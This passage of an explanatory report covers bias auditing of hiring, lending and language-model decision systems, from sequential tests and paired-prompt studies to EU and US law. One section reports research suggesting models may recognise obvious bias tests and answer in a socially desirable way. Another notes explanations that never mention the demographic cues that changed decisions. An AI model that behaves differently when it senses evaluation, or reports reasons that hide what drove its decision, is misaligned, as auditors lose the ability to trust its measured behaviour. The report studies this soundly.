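| True-positive rate, ACS | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, mostly undecided |
| True-positive rate, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751, mostly undecided | 2,757, mostly undecided | 2,512, mostly undecided |

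A model's score, such as a logit, contains more information than its decision, because approvals at 51% and 99% look the same to an auditor who sees only decisions. Using logits cut the number of questions needed to audit selection rates by more than half on both datasets. For true-positive rates, however, the ACS audit was inconclusive with logits, though it would usually have reached a conclusion with decisions alone.

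An auditor with access to scores compares the groups' average scores instead of their selection rates, and two groups can have the same average but very different shares above the cut-off. The researchers call score-based audits proxy audits and set separate tolerances for them, since a five-point gap in decisions doesn't correspond to any fixed gap in logits. An auditor could use scores to decide quickly where to look, but would still need the decisions to establish that a tool broke a rule about selection rates.

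Cases near the tolerance stay undecided because evidence accumulates roughly in proportion to the square of the distance from it. A gap of 17.2 points exceeds the 5-point tolerance by 12.2 points and a gap of 7.5 exceeds it by 2.5, so the smaller violation needs more than 20 times as much data, other things being equal. On the Adult data, the decision-only audit found the 7.5-point gap in 20% of runs and was still undecided in the other 80%.

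A fixed sample of 3,362 people gave the right answer every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had used the same people to define the right answer. The sample included everyone earning more than $50,000 in the part of the dataset set aside for the audit, so the comparison provides little evidence of how a fixed sample would perform on a larger population.

The researchers borrowed their two limits from a simpler kind of test and don't claim an exact error rate for them. In one case the auditor wrongly found a violation in two of 20 runs, although the true gap was less than one point. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the error rate, but the betting test is safer for anyone who needs a guarantee against false accusations. The advantage of the likelihood test is that it can end with a finding of compliance, whereas the betting test is inconclusive if it doesn't find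 a violation.

Neither test makes up for choosing the wrong measure. The researchers also trained a model to equalise selection rates. On the Adult data, it had a gap of 0.4 points in selection rates but 32 points in true-positive rates.

### Small groups, late outcomes and the choice of tolerance

The smallest group limits how quickly an audit can reach a result. In the betting test, the sceptic waits for a new decision on someone from each group before betting, and averages the larger group's results if there are several. Suppose nine men apply for every woman, evenly spaced, and 30% of men and 24% of women pass. Averaging the decisions on men makes each bet less noisy, so the sceptic's wealth reaches 20 after about 370 women instead of 660. But more than 3,300 men will have applied by then, so an employer with 200 applicants a month would wait about a year and a half.

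To test J + 1 groups at once, Chugg and colleagues run J games, each comparing one group with the next on the list, and raise the alarm when any game reaches J/α. New York's 14 combinations of sex and race would need 13 games and a threshold of 260. At the ideal growth rate for a six-point gap, reaching that threshold takes about 1,220 pairs, less than twice as many as a single comparison needs.

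The order of the list matters much more. If pass rates fall in equal steps from 30% for the first group to 24% for the last, each neighbouring pair differs by less than half a point, and the test needs more than 150 times as much data as comparing the first and last groups directly. Comparing every group with the largest one takes the same number of games and avoids much of this risk. But it doesn't solve the problem of small groups, and some of the 14 may have only a handful of applicants a year. With agents, it is also hard to judge how large a difference chance alone would produce among several groups.

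Error-rate measures lack outcomes for people the system rejected, and the outcomes they do use can arrive late. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes tools that use an identifier to match each late outcome to the original prediction. But if a lender needs a year to learn whether a loan is good and the vendor replaces the model every month, the vendor will have replaced it 12 times by then. The order in which outcomes arrive is also misleading, since a borrower can default on a one-year loan in the second month but can't finish repaying it until the twelfth. An auditor who adds outcomes as they come in will see the failures first, so it is better to wait and compare loans of the same age.

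Selection rates are available immediately, so they are the natural choice for an early warning. An auditor can check error rates later, when the slower data arrives.

The organisation being audited usually also chooses the tolerance. AWS tells customers to define their own fairness thresholds and to choose which traits to monitor. Ready-made defaults vary too. One of AWS's sample tools for detecting changes in input data sends an alert when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted, and another sends one when more than 5% have.

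Suppose a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women. With a tolerance of zero, it could set off an alarm within a few months at a busy employer. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm might take decades, and with ten points, or under the four-fifths rule, the tool is within the limit. A company that picks the tolerance after seeing its own results can therefore monitor continuously, follow every statistical rule and never receive an alert. An outside body should set the tolerance before monitoring starts, or the company should at least publish it.

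## Paired-prompt audits of language models, from 2023

Sequential tests need a stream of decisions about real people, which a language model may not have when an auditor first wants to examine it. One customer may use the model to screen résumés and another to assess loans, and many of its uses don't exist yet. Since 2023, researchers have therefore adapted the correspondence audit to language models. They send a model prompts that are identical except for a cue to race, sex or age, and compare the answers.

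Bertrand and Mullainathan could send each employer only a few résumés, but an auditor can give a model tens of thousands of applications and send the same ones again after an update. However, the prompts describe invented situations, and small changes to those situations can change the result. By 2026, researchers using similar methods had found bias in both directions, and they disagreed about whether current models showed any.

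### Seventy invented decisions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an influential early audit, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), and released its test questions as a dataset called DiscrimEval. They had a language model write templates for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a rental application, in which "yes" always favoured the person described. They kept 70 of the 96 templates and filled each with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. A second version stated the person's age but signalled race and gender through a name.

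They tested Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time. Instead of counting its answers, they recorded the probability it assigned to "yes" as the next word, which can reveal differences that the answers hide. If p is the probability of "yes", the team worked with the log odds,

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A group's discrimination score is the average change in the log odds compared with a 60-year-old white man. A score of zero means no difference. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. Using log odds prevents a disparity from looking small just because the model approves nearly everyone.

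Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the difference for Black people was then not statistically significant. Emotional wording increased the differences between groups and a formal list of facts reduced them, but the model favoured and disfavoured the same groups.

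Simple instructions removed most of the effect. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to decide as if it had never seen the personal details, cut the average score to about 0.15, enough to move a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

Tamkin and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or the model may have overgeneralised from training meant to counter racism and sexism. The prompts were a paragraph long, much shorter than the documents a real employer would send.

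### Different tasks and different directions

Four audits from 2024 gave more confusing results. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko) asked models for numbers, such as how much to offer someone for a used bicycle. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues) had models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues) used about 361,000 invented résumés.

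| Audit | Task for the model | Cue | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Answer yes or no | Stated traits, or a name | Favoured women and non-white people, disfavoured older people |
| Salinas and colleagues | Give a price, salary or chance of winning | First and last name | Disfavoured Black people and women, Black women most |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection | First name | Accepted Hispanic men least often in three of five models |
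| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate an application from 1 to 5 | Name, title and pronouns | Rated women and minorities moderately higher |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Name | Scored women higher and Black men lower |

The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because all four of the 2024 audits included versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the email study, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The lowest impact ratio was 0.87, so no model would have failed the four-fifths rule.

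An auditor who looks at race and sex separately can miss some disparities. In the study of invented résumés, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. Averaged over both sexes, Black candidates scored 0.07 points below white ones. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would pass. A Black woman's chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a similar white man's, and a Black man's would be 1.4 points lower.

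The measured bias also depends on the information in the prompt. Salinas and colleagues found that GPT-4's suggested opening offers for a bicycle or a car were lower when the seller had a name common among Black people. The gap disappeared when the prompt included the item's estimated value. For a house, adding a description without a price created a racial gap. Some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

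When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious cues from the teaching applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a separate model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left. A test that changes only the name can therefore miss a bias that depends on other details. The general pattern also persisted when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's guidance on discrimination.

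### Instructions that fail in realistic prompts

Anti-bias instructions had worked well in Anthropic's short prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether they would still work when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task. They used real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names, and tried four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version of the prompt, all the models showed little or no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

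With the same instructions in place, gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some single combinations reached 15 points. Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over white ones, or women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

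Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap in the Meta prompts, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by tightening its hiring standard.

For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the researchers changed the demographic cue, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no such mention in the other models' explanations either. An auditor needs to compare decisions across matched applications, because each explanation can look reasonable by itself.

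Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about white people and for prompts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that carries information about race. Let ⟨v, u⟩ be how far an activation v lies along that direction, and let b be the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit replaces v with

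v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

If the averages are 3 for one group and −1 for the other, b is 1. The edit then sets every activation to 1 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer and every token.

In the four downloadable models the researchers edited, the gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network, although they had found the direction using other cues. On a standard test of general knowledge, two models' scores fell by less than half a percentage point, and the other two fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points.

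The result is promising, but an employer that uses a model only through a vendor's interface can't edit its activations. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. Realistic tests have also found bias in different directions. *FAIRE* (2025), which also tested résumé screening, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was biased against Asian and Black candidates, whereas Karvonen and Marks found that the same model favoured Black candidates.

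### The 2026 dispute over rating and ranking

The form of the question may explain this disagreement. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this possibility with 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

When the models rated appeals individually, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and favoured Hispanic and Asian claimants by smaller amounts. When they ranked appeals, they placed Asian claimants an average of 0.067 places lower than white claimants, equivalent to one place lost in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and Black claimants ranked level with white claimants. The same models could therefore seem to favour or penalise a minority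 depending on the task.

These effects are small compared with the effect of why a person needed help. In the $10,000 task, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused it themselves. The average amounts given to white and non-white claimants differed by at most $121.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 12 profiles in each field from AgentFairBench, a test of AI agents, and gave each profile 40 different names. The models rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in groups of four.

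The researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, three tasks and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). After a correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 differences remained significant. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

The results for ratings are less clear. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half of Lukk's figure, and Black loan applicants scored 0.045 points higher. Both differences would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. A small advantage in ratings is therefore quite plausible, though it mostly disappeared in two of the models when the researchers let them reason before answering.

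Position in the list mattered about as much as any demographic cue. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in rankings was 0.049. The data can't establish which effect is larger. An auditor can cancel out the position effect by shuffling the order, as this study did, but an employer that always lists candidates alphabetically might disadvantage people with certain surnames.

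The researchers also nearly mistook an imbalance in their test for racial bias. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications more often. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. Running only part of a matched test can easily leave the groups unmatched.

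### What a null result can exclude

A test that finds no disparity may be too weak to detect one. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and ran their analysis on the altered data.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

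The analysis reliably found the two larger disparities. For the two smaller ones, the estimates were close but the intervals included zero, so an auditor would have reported no significant bias. The disputed effects are in this smaller range.

An equivalence test deals with the problem more directly. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest gap worth worrying about, and then tries to show that the true gap is smaller. For a 5% test, the whole of

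estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

must lie within the margin on either side of zero. For hiring ratings, the margin was Lukk's 0.090 points. The estimate was 0.047 and the standard error 0.023, so the upper end was about 0.084, just inside the margin. The same data thus suggest that there may be a small advantage and show that it is probably smaller than the one Lukk reported.

For hiring rankings, the margin was 0.067 places. With the original 150 groups of applications, the researchers could rule out only gaps above 0.174 places. They added 600 groups, which reduced the bound to 0.052. They had fixed the margin beforehand but decided to add the groups after seeing the first result, which makes the finding a little less convincing.

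In lending and triage, the study could have missed a gap as small as the disputed 0.067 places, because the smallest gaps it could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places. In hiring, its bound compares Black and white candidates, so it does not settle the part of the dispute about Asian claimants, on whom the significant penalty in Lukk's rankings fell. The study also allowed tied ranks, and a model forced to put identical candidates in order might behave differently. Names were the only cue, and the models might treat people differently based on dialect or an explicit statement of race.

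A gap that passes an equivalence test may still be harmful, because the margins came from another study's results rather than from a judgement about how much inequality is acceptable.

### Prompts that look like audits

In Lukk's study, the typical model always divided the money equally when it was given four applications together that differed only in the applicants' names. When the applications also described different circumstances, which disguised the comparison, it divided the money equally only 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggested that models may recognise an obvious test of bias and respond in a socially desirable way.

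Part of that increase could be noise. The average counts every model's gap as positive, whichever group it favours, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Amounts also vary more when the appeals differ, so chance alone would probably produce a larger difference between groups in the disguised test.

Vohra and Ravikiran added a control in which they showed the models four copies of an application that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, with no racial contrast. The models ranked these copies equally every time, just as they did when the names signalled different races. Equal ranks are a sensible answer to otherwise identical applications, so they aren't evidence that a model is concealing a preference. They are also weak evidence of how it would treat real applicants, who always differ in other ways.

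The researchers then showed each model its earlier prompt and asked what the prompt was for. When given a list of possible answers, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for every transparent racial comparison and for 70% of the disguised ones. They also chose it for 74% of similar prompts that contained no demographic contrast, so the list was leading them to that answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the transparent prompts as bias tests but only 2% of the disguised ones. Disguise therefore seems to work, and auditors should use an open question when they ask models whether they recognize a bias test.

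### New models and expired results

The results of even a well-designed audit apply only to the model tested, at the time of testing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on the same 24,024 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the candidate's name, and the model decided whether to invite the candidate to a telephone interview.

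| OpenAI model | Released | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 points in favour of Black names, not significant |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. An employer that audited its tool with GPT-3.5 and then switched to GPT-4o-mini would have had a report showing bias in the wrong direction.

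Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in the original data and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their panel has only one model from 2023, and Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, released the same year, already favoured non-white people. Size may matter as well as age, because a small Llama model from Meta favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while a larger one released four months later had no significant gap. More capable models aren't necessarily fairer. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that successive models got better at matching résumés to jobs, but implicit biases persisted.

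An auditor can't assume that a model is unchanged just because its name is the same. Lukk notes that providers regularly update the model behind a name, and only some offer dated versions that stay fixed. The safest approach is to rerun the test on a schedule and after every announced change.

Matched pairs make this cheaper than it sounds. Only pairs that get different answers carry information about the gap. If b pairs favour the white name and c favour the Black name, the usual test statistic is roughly

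z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so z was about 13.6. The gap would typically have become significant after about 500 pairs. Detecting the same gap with unmatched groups of applicants would take about 4,300 people per group, assuming an interview rate near 50%. The betting test, which lets auditors check the results as often as they like, would need about 750 pairs at the average growth rate with the best fixed bet.

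An auditor can also use earlier answers to choose the next questions. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this with systems that give scores. It measures the difference between groups in how well a system ranks positive examples above negative ones. After each batch of answers, the method trains two small models that roughly reproduce the scores so far, one with the largest possible difference between groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor then asks about the cases on which the two models disagree most.

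On a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made very biased, this method took 144 questions to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for a sample balanced across groups. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model asked to guess people's occupations from their biographies, it took 340 questions instead of 1,748. If an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the reduction was smaller, from 212 questions to 148.

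The researchers could see when the error was small enough because they knew the right answer. A real auditor would have to trust the range between the two small models, which began to imitate the audited system reliably only after 500 to 750 questions. The method also needs examples with known correct answers and group labels. It could help an independent auditor who must repeat a test often, but the savings will depend heavily on the system.

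### Replaying real conversations

Invented prompts may not resemble what people actually ask. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used records of real conversations instead. It studied whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently, rather than how a model judges other people. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers took the first message of a conversation and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else.

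One public example was a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT suggests education projects to a user called Mary and engineering projects to a user called John, the answers may reinforce a stereotype. But ChatGPT's answers also vary at random, so the researchers counted the pairs that matched a stereotype and subtracted the pairs that reversed it, so that random differences would cancel out.

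To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal information and had a language model read the private conversations and compare the answers. They published only totals and general labels, after checking that the labels revealed nothing about individual users. Human raters checked the model's judgements using conversations from two public datasets, and agreed with it closely on gender stereotypes but less closely on racial ones.

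The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of conversations. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. For a random sample of English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand cases per million conversations at a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The average also hid large differences between tasks. The team identified 66 common tasks, which accounted for about a third of prompts. Requests to write a story had the highest rates of harmful stereotypes, above 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. For every other model, the rate was below 1% on all tasks. The researchers also compared four models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. The finished models showed about 3 to 12 times less bias on the tasks tested.

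Replaying conversations under different names can't detect every kind of unequal treatment, because people from different groups may also write differently or ask about different things, and changing the name doesn't change that. The study also couldn't measure how the answers affected users. Because the conversations are private, nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the figures. The company did publish how its models receive a user's name and profile, so outside researchers can run the same kind of test on public conversations.

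## Legal duties to monitor, and the dispute over disparate impact, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI decided for itself whether to test ChatGPT for bias and how much to publish. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states want to require some of this work, including after a system is in use. The EU has written the most detailed duties but postponed them until late 2027. Over 2025 and 2026, the US federal government abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory behind most audits of outcomes, while several states kept or extended it.

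### The EU's duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", usually the vendor.

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The vendor must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. But the article doesn't specify a fairness measure, how often to test, or how large a disparity requires action. The European Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since July 27, 2026, replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. This lets vendors fit the plan to their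 product, but will make it harder for outsiders to compare plans.

A larger problem is that the vendor has the duty to monitor while the deployer has most of the data. A hiring vendor may see its tool's scores, but only the employer knows whom it hired and how well those people performed. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, inform the vendor "where relevant", and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months can't match them with performance reviews a year after hiring.

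Vendors can try to fill this gap with contracts. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus strengthens the rules on written agreements between vendors of high-risk systems and the companies that supply their models and other components. Those rules help a vendor learn about a model it bought, but they don't oblige an employer to send back its hiring results. The gap closes only if the deployer becomes the provider, for example by substantially modifying the system, because the same organisation then has both the duty to monitor and the data.

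### Systems that keep changing

Article 15 covers feedback loops like the one in predictive policing. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the vendor must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The same loop can form when a vendor retrains a tool every quarter on the tool's own logs, but it is less clear how Article 15 applies if the tool stays fixed between releases.

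Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Vendors of hiring and credit tools generally do this themselves. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the vendor did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the vendor specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

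The Act therefore allows a vendor to certify a range of planned changes rather than one fixed model. For example, a vendor could document that it will retrain its tool every month and release a new version only if every group's impact ratio is at least 0.90. The plan would cover a version whose lowest ratio is 0.93, but probably not one that replaces the underlying language model and has a ratio of 0.75. The Act sets no minimum ratio, though, and a vendor could try to write a plan broad enough to cover almost any update. How well this works will depend on how strictly regulators read the plans.

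The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The EU blames the postponement on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapters, but vendors have few requirements to monitor their systems against until the high-risk rules apply.

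Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years if the vendor made no significant design changes. Design change is a poor test of whether a tool needs monitoring, since the study of surgical predictions found that disparities grew in models nobody had changed. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to delay improving a flawed tool.

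### Permission to use sensitive data

Audits need data on people's protected traits, but EU data protection law puts ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation in "special categories" that organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Auditors can usually test for disparities by sex or age more easily, because neither trait is in these categories.

The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models. The European Union reasons that deployers' actions can also create bias. Organisations may process the data only when it is strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also record why they needed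 the data, restrict who can see it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The conditions complicate some kinds of continuous audit. No other party may receive or access the data, so an employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity would have to calculate the selection rates itself and give the vendor only the totals. Under the deletion rule, an employer could keep anonymous monthly counts to follow a trend, but a later auditor couldn't calculate a different measure from the individual records.

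Article 4a permits, but does not require, bias testing for deployers and for systems that are not high-risk. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) criticises this approach, partly because the forum wanted stronger duties to prevent discrimination. It also argues that easier processing of sensitive data is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. That risk is real, but an organisation without data on disability can't measure how its tool treats disabled people.

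### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as described in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" for lending. The CFPB removed the test a year after the order, in a final rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective from July 21. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

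The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact when supervising lenders, so the rule mainly makes the change harder for a later administration to reverse. Courts may not accept the agency's reading of the law. For now, though, the CFPB no longer expects lenders to search for less discriminatory models, as Upstart's monitor wanted Upstart to do. But the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgage lenders, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

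For employment, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9. The office would keep disparate-impact liability only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and would limit it in three ways:

1. The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.
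2. The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
3. The worker must also identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account.

The first limit is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, but Duke Power lost in 1971 over requirements of both kinds. The office answers that Duke Power's record of segregation had created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The third limit would exclude many alternatives that auditors find in practice. Upstart's Model 2, for example, narrowed the approval gap but was slightly less accurate, so it would fail a similar test in lending.

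The opinion has limited effect in court. It binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and it doesn't change Title VII or end private lawsuits. It also doesn't address age discrimination. But it has weakened the federal system for measuring outcomes. The EEOC has sent the White House, for review, its plan to withdraw the disparate-impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission also voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. The EEOC had used those figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, though they couldn't show whether a screening tool was biased because they covered workers rather than applicants.

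### The states

Colorado passed the broadest state law in 2024. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and, each year, to assess a system's impact and check whether it was discriminating. The law never took effect. Legislators replaced it on May 14, 2026 with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

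The details of Colorado's rules are still unsettled. The October 2026 draft covers meaningful human review, among other things. Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least 12 months to comply in a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The state's attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold in October because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the earlier law.

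California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules, in force since October 1, 2025, that apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, to hiring software and other automated decision systems. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. When someone sues, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. The rules don't require an audit, but an employer that tests each version of its tool will have a stronger defence than one that tested only an earlier version.

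Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers, whatever the employer intended. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 1, 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* (Barnes & Thornburg) notes that several states, including California, Illinois and Minnesota, also have their own workforce reporting rules.

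The federal government may try to override some of these laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the Trump administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws in July 2026, and that the proposal mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

### Mobley v. Workday

State and federal discrimination laws mostly concern employers, but a California lawsuit is testing whether a software vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its hiring software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May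 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age-discrimination claim. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

These rulings mean that a vendor can't count on an early dismissal just because its customers make the final decision, but none of them found that Workday's software discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds at trial, vendors will have a much stronger reason to measure outcomes across all their customers.

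More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group claim and to refuse permission for wider claims about race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the people who joined. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

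Workday argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over did not include it. Records matter here because the missing data weakens the applicants' case without showing that the tool treated older people fairly.

The second is that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Individual accounts can't settle whether the feature disadvantaged older applicants. Suppose employers with the feature on advance 10% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones, while the others advance 10% of both. Where the feature is on, the impact ratio for older applicants is 0.5. But 95% of older applicants would report failure at those employers and 90% at the others, so most accounts would be similar. The court would need selection rates by age for each job,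 with a record of which features were on.

### The argument over unequal outcomes

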